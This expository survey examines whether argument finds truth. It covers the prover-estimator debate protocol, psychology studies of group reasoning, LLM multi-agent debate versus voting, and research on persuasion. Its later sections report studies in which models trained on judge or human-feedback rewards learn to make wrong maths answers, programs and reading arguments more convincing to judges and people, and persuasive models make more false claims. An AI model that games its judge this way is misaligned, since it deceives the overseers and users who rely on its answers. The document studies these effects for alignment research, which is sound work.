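In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the proposer can again leave out detail, but the critic no longer has to find the mistake. The critic only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question. The critic estimates the probability that the answer is yes, and the proposer earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more closely they agree.
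2. The proposer says whether the critic's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few subclaims.
3. The critic gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the main question. If they differ from the critic's earlier estimate in the direction the proposer predicted, the proposer gains in proportion to the difference. If they differ in the other direction, it loses.
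5. The proposer picks a subclaim, and the players repeat the process for higher stakes. At the lowest level, human judgement replaces the critic's probabilities.

Suppose a dishonest proposer offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The critic can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 10 per cent chance of being false, which is consistent with its estimate that the main answer is wrong. Whichever subclaim the proposer picks, the critic's estimate is probably off by only 10 percentage points. If the proposer uses the same trick again, the next estimate is likely to be off by about one point, so the proposer gains almost nothing.

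Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any proposer there is a critic whose probabilities the proposer can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. That critic needs more computing power than the proposer, and the bound on how much more it needs grows at least eightfold with each additional subclaim. For ten subclaims, these increases alone multiply the bound by more than a billion, so the protocol suits arguments that split into only a few parts at a time.

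A dishonest critic can use the same tactic against an honest proposer. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. The critic can say that exactly one is false. It is then completely wrong about the conclusion but only 10 points off on each subclaim, so the proposer can expose only a small error in any one of them.

To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the honest proposer's argument is stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion must change with a probability of at most

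ρ × ε

where ρ (rho) measures how fragile the argument is. For ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10. Now suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and 8 out of 12 do. Two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. A critic who doesn't say which two must give each of the eight a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. Fragile arguments are also much slower to learn from. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ multiplied by itself once for each level of the debate. With four levels, that is 256 for the drug studies and 10,000 for the ten essential subclaims.

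Only the honest proposer needs a stable argument. A good enough critic can defeat a false argument even if it is unstable, but a true claim may lose if every argument the proposer can find for it is unstable. The protocol therefore favors true claims that have more evidence than they strictly need. This seems reasonable for questions about a drug, but less so for mathematics, where one wrong step often invalidates a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a proof checker could handle the mathematical subclaims and leave the rest to debate. They also report that an earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem that they have since fixed.

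### Best play and what training reaches

The theorems are about debaters that play optimally or nearly so. Irving and colleagues hoped that in every equilibrium both models would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could, but *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) notes that their paper did not formally analyse the game. Irving and colleagues also said they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should settle at an equilibrium.

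They describe one way competition might fail to make true claims win. While learning to be honest, both models also learn to expose lies. Once neither lies, they get no practice at exposing lies and forget how. One then starts lying again and wins for a while. Training each model against earlier versions of its opponent may prevent this, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a more definite result for the prover-estimator protocol. It applies to equilibria in which the proposer commits to a strategy first and the critic then responds almost as well as it can. If the proposer can answer all the subclaims and has stable arguments on nearly every question, then in any such equilibrium it answers nearly every question correctly. They therefore recommend updating the critic several times for each update to the proposer, so that the proposer always learns against a critic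 that has adapted to its current strategy.

Their proof shows that a good enough critic exists, but it doesn't provide a way to train one. It builds the critic step by step, comparing its probabilities with the right answers each time, and nobody has those answers for the questions debate is meant to settle. Ordinary training may not find such a critic.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could use the proposer's average reward to tell whether training had worked, because the best critic would keep the reward of a proposer that was often wrong below a known level. But a proposer can also earn a high reward because its critic is weak, so developers would need separate evidence that the critic was good. For example, they could plant errors in arguments and count how many the critic detected, but this would mostly test it on mistakes that somebody already knew how to make.

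## Whether groups of arguers find the truth

The theorems about debate describe players who argue almost perfectly. Psychologists have studied ordinary people arguing among themselves, without a judge or a prize for winning. Their best-known result comes from Wason's four-card task.

### Four cards, alone and in groups

The four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Testing it requires turning over the E and the 7. Many people turn over the 4 instead of the 7, but the 4 can't break the rule, because a consonant may have an even number on its back too.

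David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this task to 143 undergraduates and published the results in 1998. Of the 32 students who worked alone, 9 per cent chose E and 7. The rest worked in 20 groups of five or six, and 15 of the groups (75 per cent) got it right. Half of the groups started talking at once, and 70 per cent of these succeeded. The other half let their members try the task alone first, and 80 per cent of these succeeded. Mercier and Sperber's contrast between about 10 per cent alone and 80 per cent in groups uses the higher figure.

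It also compares individual students with groups of five or six. If each student has a 9 per cent chance of solving the task, the chance that a group includes someone who would solve it is 38 per cent for a group of five and 43 per cent for a group of six. So if every group had adopted its best member's answer, about 40 per cent would have succeeded. The actual figure is well above that, even allowing for the small number of groups, which suggests that some groups worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

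Later studies found similar improvements, including two in Japan, where some psychologists had expected a dislike of open disagreement to interfere. Most people don't expect the improvement. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, reports six studies in which people estimated how well individuals and groups would do on the four-card task. Even specialists underestimated the groups.

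### Argument, confidence or copying

Discussion makes a group more accurate only if it moves more people from wrong answers to right ones than from right answers to wrong ones. Suppose 20 per cent of people start out right. If 40 per cent of the others switch to the right answer and nobody abandons it, 52 per cent end up right. Good arguments could cause this, but people might also follow whoever sounds most confident or go along with the majority. That would help only when the confident person or the majority was right.

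In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave 42 students in Paris the bat-and-ball puzzle and two similar ones. They then showed the students a short printed argument from an earlier participant, with no sign of how confident that participant had been. Students with the wrong answer who read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases, while students with the right answer who read an argument for a wrong one switched in none of 35.

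A larger experiment used a different problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she is unmarried, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people say it's impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

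Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 39 per cent switched after reading a single argument, and nearly all of them could then explain why. Those who had been most confident in their wrong answer switched about as often as the rest. In a changed version of the question, where "impossible to tell" was the right answer and the same argument was no longer valid, it persuaded only one person in 26.

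People who argue face to face can hear how sure the others are. Trouche and colleagues had students discuss the Linda problem in groups of three to five, and analysed 22 groups. The share of students with the right answer rose from 22 to 63 per cent. Eleven groups had at least one member who was right beforehand, and all 11 ended up right, including four in which someone else was the most confident. Three other groups found the answer although none of their members had it beforehand. The researchers left out one group that had a right member but gave another answer, on the grounds that a widower might be neither married nor unmarried.

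In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) tested copying and status with the same problem. The table covers people who began with the usual wrong answer.

| What they learned next | Share who switched to the right answer |
|---|---|
| 45 of 50 earlier participants chose the right answer | 0% |
| The experimenters say this is the right answer | 39% |
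| An argument for each answer, with the right one in the minority | 47% |
| An argument for each answer, with the right one in the majority | 62% |
| The experimenters' word and an argument | 78% |

The gap between 47 and 62 per cent is small enough to be due to chance. Authority clearly had some effect, but only 7 of the 22 people who took the experimenters' word for it could then give a valid explanation, so most of them would have struggled to convince anyone else. Arguments were passed on more successfully in another experiment, where each participant read an argument written by someone whom an earlier argument had convinced. After eight generations, the arguments were still as persuasive as at the start. The researchers passed on only complete arguments, which must have helped, since incomplete ones persuaded 22 per cent of readers and complete ones persuaded 50 per cent.

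Claidière and colleagues also seated 226 students in 12 groups of 11 to 25. Half of the groups could talk, while the others could only show their neighbours their answers. The right answer spread much faster in the groups that talked, in one case starting with only 2 students out of 14. But in another group that talked, nobody had the right answer at the start, and the group never found it.

Groups do sometimes follow a confident member who is wrong. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident person was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues saw something similar when they gave 10-year-olds three arithmetic problems. On two of the problems, the right answer prevailed in 14 of the 15 discussions in which somebody already had it. On the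 third, it prevailed in only 8 of 13, and the more confident children often got their way.

Groups can also learn the four-card task without discussing it. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* replaced discussion with auctions in which participants had conflicting interests, and found that people learned just as much. It attributes the learning to pooled information and feedback from payoffs. People in an ordinary discussion get no such feedback, so the auctions are closer than discussion to training with a verifiable reward.

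### When the truth wins

Psychologists call the pattern in these groups "truth wins", meaning that one member with the right answer is enough for the whole group to adopt it. It depends on the answer being demonstrable. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for this in 1986:

- The group agrees on a system for settling the question, such as arithmetic or logic.
- The group has enough information to find the answer.
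- Members who are wrong can recognise the right answer when somebody proposes it.
- The member who is right has the ability, the motivation and the time to demonstrate it.

When all four hold, discussion can lead a group to the right answer even when a majority vote beforehand would have been wrong. Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, tested 1,958 visitors to a science festival in 11 French towns, in groups that averaged nearly 60 people. The visitors thought alone for five minutes and then talked to their neighbours. The share of right answers rose from 12 to 84 per cent on the Linda problem, and from 41 to 91 per cent on a version of the bat and ball. A majority vote would have given the right answer in 2 of 13 groups before the discussion and in all 13 after it. The study had no comparison group that kept thinking in silence, but the share of right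 answers rose much faster once people began to talk.

Demonstrability is a matter of degree. Some of the visitors estimated how many lifts the Empire State Building has (73) or how many goals players scored at the 2010 World Cup (145). Nobody can prove such an answer from shared knowledge, but people can give reasons for going higher or lower. Discussion reduced the average person's error from 55 to 48 lifts and from 96 to 52 goals. The groups' average estimates became more accurate for the lifts but not for the goals. Nearly everyone had guessed too low on the lifts, and discussion raised their estimates. For the goals, it mostly made the extreme guesses on both sides less extreme, and those errors had already cancelled out in the average.

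Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, tested whether groups still settle on the correct answer when the subject is controversial. Argentine psychology students judged whether conclusions followed logically from premises, first alone and then in groups of three to five. Accuracy rose from 71 to 78 per cent in a study of 115 students judging arguments about ordinary facts, and from 67 to 77 per cent in a study of 111 judging arguments about abortion. These gains are far smaller than those on Wason's card task.

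For the factual arguments, truth-wins fitted 79 per cent of the groups' answers, and a majority rule, under which a group follows any two-thirds majority, fitted 69 per cent. For the abortion arguments, the majority rule fitted 48 per cent and truth-wins 21 per cent. Massolo and Traversi suggest that members may have been trying to persuade each other of a position on abortion instead of the right answer, though they call this explanation highly speculative.

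The contrast is doubtful because the first two percentages are shares of all the groups' answers, while the other two are shares of only the right ones. The cases where exactly one member had been right allow a more direct comparison. In those cases, the group gave the right answer 27 per cent of the time in the factual study and 7 times out of 17 (41 per cent) in the abortion study. A lone right member therefore did no worse on the controversial subject, but didn't reliably lead the group to the right answer in either study.

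The format of the questions may explain this. With only two possible answers, half of those who guess will be right, but they can't show the others why, so Laughlin's fourth condition fails. Trouche and colleagues avoided the problem by counting people as right only if they also gave a valid justification. The students in the abortion study disagreed little in any case, because 92 per cent of them were on the same side.

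Groups in the factual study also became more willing to accept arguments in general. They accepted 93 per cent of the valid ones, compared with 73 per cent for individuals, and about 37 per cent of the invalid ones, compared with 31 per cent. The difference for invalid arguments could be due to chance. Still, groups seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a conclusion might follow than to notice that it doesn't.

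### Where discussion fails

Moshman acknowledges that groups can be less rational than their members. One way this happens is that members don't share information the group needs. Suppose three people are choosing between two flats. The first flat has three advantages, and each person knows about a different one. The second has two advantages, and everyone knows about both. Each person therefore knows of one advantage of the first flat and two of the second, so all three prefer the second, although together they know of more advantages of the first. Since they agree from the start, they have no reason to argue, and they may never mention the advantages that only one of them knows.

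Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated the problem in 1985 with groups of students choosing a candidate for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of the groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that the best candidate looked worse to each member, fewer than a quarter did. This can happen without anyone being biased or dishonest. Dividing the information this way breaks Laughlin's third and fourth conditions, because no member starts with the right answer, and none can recognise it without facts that somebody else has.

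Discussion among people who already agree can also make their views more extreme, which psychologists call group polarization. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, assembled groups of residents from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and separate groups from Colorado Springs, a conservative one. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, in private, the people from Boulder gave more liberal answers than before and those from Colorado Springs gave more conservative ones. Members of the same group also disagreed less with one another.

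Becoming more confident can be reasonable. If three people each have independent evidence that makes a claim twice as likely as not, their evidence together puts the odds at eight to one. But in a like-minded group the evidence is rarely independent, and because of myside bias people mostly contribute reasons for the shared view. When two sides move apart on a question with a right answer, at least one of them is moving away from the answer. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts this failure.

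Many disputes have no agreed method for settling them. Mercier and Claidière also asked festival visitors how much compensation someone should get for losing a little finger at work, but drew no strong conclusions from the answers because there was no right one to compare them with. When a group reaches agreement on a question like this, researchers can't tell whether it has found a good answer or just stopped disagreeing.

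### Whether biased members can make a better group

If each person looks for reasons on one side, as Ella and Dick did with their bridge designs, a group may cover more ground for the same effort. Gabriel and O'Connor (2024) tested a related idea with computer simulations in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* The agents repeatedly choose between two options, such as two medical treatments, without knowing which works more often. Each agent tries the option it thinks is better, shares the results with its neighbours, and updates its beliefs.

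A group of unbiased agents can give up on the better option too soon. Suppose a new treatment works 55 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent. In about 26 per cent of ten-patient trials, the new treatment will fail more often than it works. If everyone hears about an unlucky trial early on and believes it, they may all go back to the old treatment, and nobody will collect the results that would correct the mistake.

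Gabriel and O'Connor made their agents biased by letting them ignore results that seemed unlikely given what they already believed. Moderately biased agents were less likely to accept a surprising result but could still do so. Groups of these agents settled on the better option more often than unbiased groups, because some members kept testing each option for longer. A stronger bias, which made agents reject surprising results outright, did harm because members who had settled on the worse option could no longer learn from the others, however much evidence there was.

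Bias therefore helps a group when it delays agreement but harms the group when it prevents agreement. The simulation supports part of the argument about dividing labour, but its agents only share results. They don't look for arguments or gain by persuading one another. For bias to help a group of real people, they would also have to start with some disagreement, since biased members who all favour the same option would abandon the other one faster.

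### Language models that argue without being trained to

Researchers can also prompt a group of language models to criticise one another's answers. Unlike in debate training, the models aren't rewarded for winning and their weights don't change. In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's thesis at the University of Bath, Pecher (2026) used such groups to test the argumentative theory.

The main experiment used four models, ranging in size from Ministral 3, with 3 billion weights, to Mistral Large, with 675 billion. They answered 100 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. In each of four rounds, every model criticised the other three models' answers and then revised its own. Pecher told the critics to point out errors, hoping to prevent polite agreement.

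The models' scores moved closer together and the group as a whole improved. It didn't improve when the criticism was irrelevant, or when each model revised its answers alone. Groups of four copies of one model didn't improve either, whatever the model's size, and the smaller models got slightly worse. Pecher concludes that debate needs diverse views, as the argumentative theory predicts.

The results also fit a simpler explanation, that weaker models copied stronger ones. A group of four identical models has no stronger member to copy. In a later test, eight fixed critics, some of them very large, commented on the answers of smaller models. The score of Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights rose from 51 to 78 per cent in three rounds, while the version with 27 billion rose only from 72 to 74. The smaller version might have used the content of the criticism, or it might have adopted the answer most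 of the critics preferred. A group of four different small models got worse, so diversity alone wasn't enough. But copying can't explain everything, because in a group of four different medium-sized models, scores rose modestly above the best starting score of any member.

Pecher also read the debates on ten of the questions closely. Out of 160 answers over the four rounds, the models got 14 more right when debating than when revising alone, according to the thesis's table (18 according to the text). The three smaller models improved, while Mistral Large gave seven fewer right answers. Models were right about 90 per cent of the time after valid criticism and 53 per cent after invalid criticism. But Pecher counted criticism as valid if it supported the right answer, and an easy question will tend to produce both valid criticism and right answers.

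Some of the failures resemble those of human groups. The models made no progress on a question that depended on memory, about the exact words the Queen says to her mirror in Disney's *Snow White*. Models that had been right often switched to the answer of a wrong majority. A few times, Qwen3 Coder gradually persuaded the whole group that Mistral Large was also a Qwen3 Coder model, although the record of the debate clearly showed otherwise.

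The thesis has no significance tests, and it doesn't compare debate with a vote. That comparison matters because debate takes many model calls. Four models need 4 calls to answer a question, and each round of debate adds 12 critiques and 4 revisions, which makes 68 calls after four rounds. With 68 calls, each model could instead answer the question 17 times from scratch, and the researcher could take the most common answer. Debate would still use more computation than this vote, because its prompts get longer with every round.

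Voting of this kind improves accuracy on questions the model gets right more often than not, and reduces it on questions the model usually gets wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60 per cent of the time. The majority of 17 separate attempts is then right about 80 per cent of the time. If the model picks the right answer only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 20 per cent of the time.

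Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effects of voting and debate on seven benchmarks and found that majority voting accounted for most of the improvement that other researchers had credited to debate. They also modelled debate mathematically and proved that, under their assumptions, it doesn't change a model's average chance of being right. For example, if three of five models are right and each then adopts the answer of a randomly chosen member, the expected number of right answers is still three. Debate raises that number only if something biases the switching towards right answers.

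When human groups discuss the bat and ball or the Linda problem, people tend to switch from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. In Trouche and colleagues' two main experiments with printed arguments, nobody gave up a right answer. Models seem to show much less of this asymmetry, or none. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that models often changed from right answers to wrong ones after reading their peers' responses, and that debate could reduce accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. This may be partly because developers train models to be agreeable.

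The studies of people and models also used different kinds of questions. Psychologists chose puzzles on which most people make the same mistake, so voting fails and a single good argument can make a large difference. On many benchmark questions, a model's most common answer is already right, so there are fewer errors for an argument to correct. A fairer test would compare debate with voting, using the same amount of compute, on problems that most models get wrong but whose solutions they can recognise.

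## Whether a judge can be won by a wrong answer

People who solve a puzzle together usually gain nothing when the others accept one of their wrong answers, but a model in training does if its reward is a judge's verdict. How much the model gains depends on how many wrong answers it gives and how many of them the judge accepts.

### What a verdict pays for

The share of a model's answers that a judge accepts is

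accuracy × acceptance rate for right answers + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, applied this formula to a small language model, Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, that judged its own answers to school maths problems. Before training, the model got 20.9 per cent of the problems right. As a judge, it accepted 96.4 per cent of the right answers and 65.1 per cent of the wrong ones:

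0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 ≈ 0.716

It therefore accepted about 72 per cent of its own answers, although barely a fifth of them were right.

If training raises the model's accuracy by one percentage point, one answer in a hundred changes from wrong to right. The judge is 31.3 points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, so overall acceptance rises by about 0.31 of a point. This gain is proportional to the judge's discrimination. If training instead makes wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge's false-positive rate rises by one point, acceptance rises by about 0.79 of a point, because 79.1 per cent of the answers are wrong. This gain is proportional to the share of wrong answers, and here it is 2.5 times the gain from accuracy. The model could also make its right answers more convincing, but this judge already accepted nearly all of them.

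This comparison ignores how hard each gain is to learn. A model that can't do the arithmetic may learn to sound right more easily than to be right, and the reverse may hold for a model that only needs to check its work. The balance also depends on how accurate the model already is. If it were right 90 per cent of the time and the judge were equally able to tell right answers from wrong ones, a gain in accuracy would be rewarded three times as much as an equal gain in how convincing its errors are.

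### Errors that became more convincing

Zhou then trained the model on its own verdicts. For each problem, the model wrote four answers and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training raised the probability of accepted answers relative to rejected ones. After two rounds of 128 problems each, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new problems, using an answer key the judge never saw.

| | Before self-play | After self-play |
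|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| False-positive rate | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Discrimination | 31 points | 6 points |

In the right-hand column, the top two figures are averages of three runs, and the bottom two come from the run with the weakest effect. After self-play, another point of accuracy would raise acceptance by only 0.06 points.

On a sample of 128 problems, the untrained version of the judge accepted 89 per cent of the wrong answers written after training, up from 65 per cent before. The same weights wrote and judged the answers, so training could have made the judge more lenient, but that can't explain this rise, because the untrained judge did not change. In a control experiment, Zhou kept the training method but rewarded matches with the answer key instead. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's leniency hardly changed,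 so rewarding the judge's verdict caused the inflation.

The new wrong answers were shorter than the old ones and tidily structured, but their arithmetic was wrong. Zhou takes this as evidence that the model hadn't just learned a presentation trick. However, a shorter answer gives a judge fewer steps in which to find a mistake, so brevity may have helped make the answers convincing.

Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted a larger share of wrong answers. Meta's Llama accepted 57 per cent, up from 48, and Google's Gemma accepted 92 per cent, up from 76. A Qwen model more than three times the size of the original accepted 77 per cent, up from 57. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* similarly reports that models trained against reasoning judges learned to deceive stronger judges as well.

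Requiring several judges to agree gave limited protection. In the run with the weakest effect, the original Qwen model, Llama and Gemma all accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would still have accepted about 47 per cent, so the panel failed mostly because each judge was often fooled, and only slightly because they were fooled by the same answers. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent.

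### Where there are few errors to accept

Zhou deliberately produced the low accuracy by making the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. The judge's acceptance rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, because only wrong answers can be wrongly accepted. The gap was 74 points when the model was right a fifth of the time. When the model could reason at length, it got 84 per cent of a related set of problems right, and the gap was 9 points. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, the model was right 89 per cent of the time, and the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the model got right.

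In the maths test with full reasoning, the judge still accepted 54 per cent of the wrong answers after self-play. The gap was small because there were few wrong answers to accept, not because the judge was good.

Low accuracy also occurs without suppression, when a problem is hard for the model. Zhou had a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, with full reasoning, and then judge them. Picking a program at random gave a gap of 20 points between the judge's acceptance rate and the share of programs that worked. Picking the program the judge rated highest widened the gap to 59 points, while the share that worked rose only from 27 to 29 per cent. Choosing among 16 attempts was enough to find wrong programs that the judge rated highly, even though nobody had trained the model on these verdicts.

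The incentive doesn't always produce the behaviour. Zhou repeated the self-play experiment five times with a Gemma model, changing only the random seed. In three runs, the false-positive rate rose from 54 per cent to between 75 and 82 per cent, with no clear change in accuracy. In the other two, it didn't rise. The formula gives the direction in which reward pushes a model, but chance can decide whether the behaviour appears in a short training run.

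### A judge that answers first

Zhou made the same judge much harder to fool by having it write down its own answer before comparing that answer with the proposed one. The judge then accepted only 1.2 per cent of the wrong answers. It had accepted 71.9 per cent when told only to work out the problem again and to reject the proposed answer if uncertain. The proposed answer was visible in both cases, so the difference came from the judge committing to its own answer first.

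There is a simple limit on how often such a judge can go wrong. It accepts an answer only if it matches its own, so it can accept a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

The judge's accuracy on the problems that the proposer got wrong was about 93 per cent, so a judge that worked independently could accept at most about 7 per cent of the wrong answers. When Zhou only told the judge to recompute, it accepted 71.9 per cent, about ten times that limit. The answer in front of it must have influenced its working.

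The remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, a judge whose own answer is 10 cents will accept everyone who says 10 cents and reject everyone who correctly says 5, so using its verdicts as rewards would reinforce the wrong answer. If a judge can solve only a fifth of the problems, the limit allows it to accept up to 80 per cent of wrong answers. It may accept far fewer, because wrong answers to the same problem can differ, but it will also reject most of the right answers it couldn't have found itself.

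Zhou's coding experiment shows this dependence on the judge's ability. When judges had to commit to their own solution first, the gap for the favourite of 16 programs fell from 38 to 23 points with an 8-billion-parameter judge. It rose from 59 to 64 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

The school maths experiment was unusually favourable to the remedy because the judge could solve 93 per cent of the problems. The same model got only 21 per cent right with its reasoning suppressed. Developers could use a judge like this to train a quick model to match a slower one, but not to check answers beyond the judge's ability, which is the problem that adding a critic is meant to solve. The method also needs answers that can be compared exactly, which rules out most essays and advice.

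Zhou also used a stricter version of this judge to provide the reward in self-play. This version solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Two rounds of training with it stopped the proposer from learning to mislead, but the proposer's accuracy at maths stayed roughly flat.

### People as judges of trained models

A person with limited time may be as easy to fool as a small model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates people's judgements. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned more for judging correctly.

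| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, model of general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The models that answered reading questions learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The programming model learned to write faulty programs that passed all the tests the human judges thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

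The study became a standard example of the danger, but its reading experiments had a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the model supplying the reward never saw the passage. The model answering the questions saw only the beginning, which didn't contain enough information to find the answer in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The model supplying the reward therefore had almost no way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the model answering the questions could improve its score only by sounding better.

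Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the reward and accuracy no longer moved in opposite directions. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the original model didn't learn to answer correctly, but it may have learned to mislead partly because it was an older model or because it didn't reason before answering.

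Chandna and colleagues tested only the version that used general preferences, and they didn't repeat the part with human judges. In the programming task, the models saw incomplete versions of roughly a third of the problems, which is less severe. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their result shows that a model may still learn to be accurate if it has the information it needs and accuracy is the easier way to earn the reward.

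The original finding about people also holds in a narrower form. Wen and colleagues showed that answers developed to please a judge who couldn't check them also misled people who could have checked them with more time. The human judges had the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens it was too long to read carefully in three minutes.

### Persuasion and accuracy in political conversations

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, in which 19 language models tried to change the political views of 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers also checked the accuracy of the models' 466,769 factual claims. The study can show whether persuasive models make more false claims, but it can't give a false-positive rate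 for the conclusions, because a policy position has no answer key.

Models persuaded people most when they offered many facts. They moved opinion by 10.6 points on average when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 points when just told to be persuasive. Storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and other psychological techniques did less well. But the instruction to use facts made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time with that instruction and 78 per cent with the other instructions.

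One experiment came close to selection by an audience. The researchers trained a model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose among at least 12 replies at each turn. With two open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The loss in accuracy was small, but a few rounds of choosing among replies is much weaker selection than thousands of steps of RL.

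When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive model, prompt and other settings, the AI made 22.5 factual claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate. Across the study, the AI averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, and 16 per cent were inaccurate. The most persuasive setup therefore produced about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones per conversation, compared with about 5 accurate and 1 inaccurate in an average conversation.

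The false claims seem to have been a by-product. Telling one model to make up information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false claims weren't more persuasive. But if false claims persuade as well as true ones, an audience's reactions don't reward a model for checking its facts. A model rewarded for the number of claims it makes will run out of relevant facts it can state reliably and start adding doubtful claims.

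In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, whom they paid to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The models made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human typing speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

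Listeners were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, but 13 groups are too few to give the difference much weight. The effects also faded, with the AI models' average falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

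### When accuracy helps to persuade

People do better when a question has a definite answer and they have money at stake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a two-option quiz. A persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6 per cent of the time when it was right and 45.7 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, who earned money when they succeeded, the figures were 85.1 and 35.4 per cent.

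The quiz takers' discrimination was therefore about 43 points when Claude was persuading them and 50 when people were. Suppose a model chose its own answers and faced a judge who discriminated as well as the quiz takers did with Claude. Once it was right more than 57 per cent of the time, it would gain more from becoming more accurate than from making its errors more convincing. This may be too optimistic, because some quiz takers already knew the answer and Claude hadn't trained on their reactions. On the other hand, Claude's influence faded over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' influence didn't.

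Accurate facts can also change beliefs that people hold for poor reasons. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited people who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each event, a model talked with them about the theory. Their belief fell about 7 points more than that of people who discussed an unrelated topic with the model. Reading a list of known facts did much less, so people seem to have needed replies to their own reasons. But no model argued for the theories, so the experiment can't show that truth had an advantage over falsehood.

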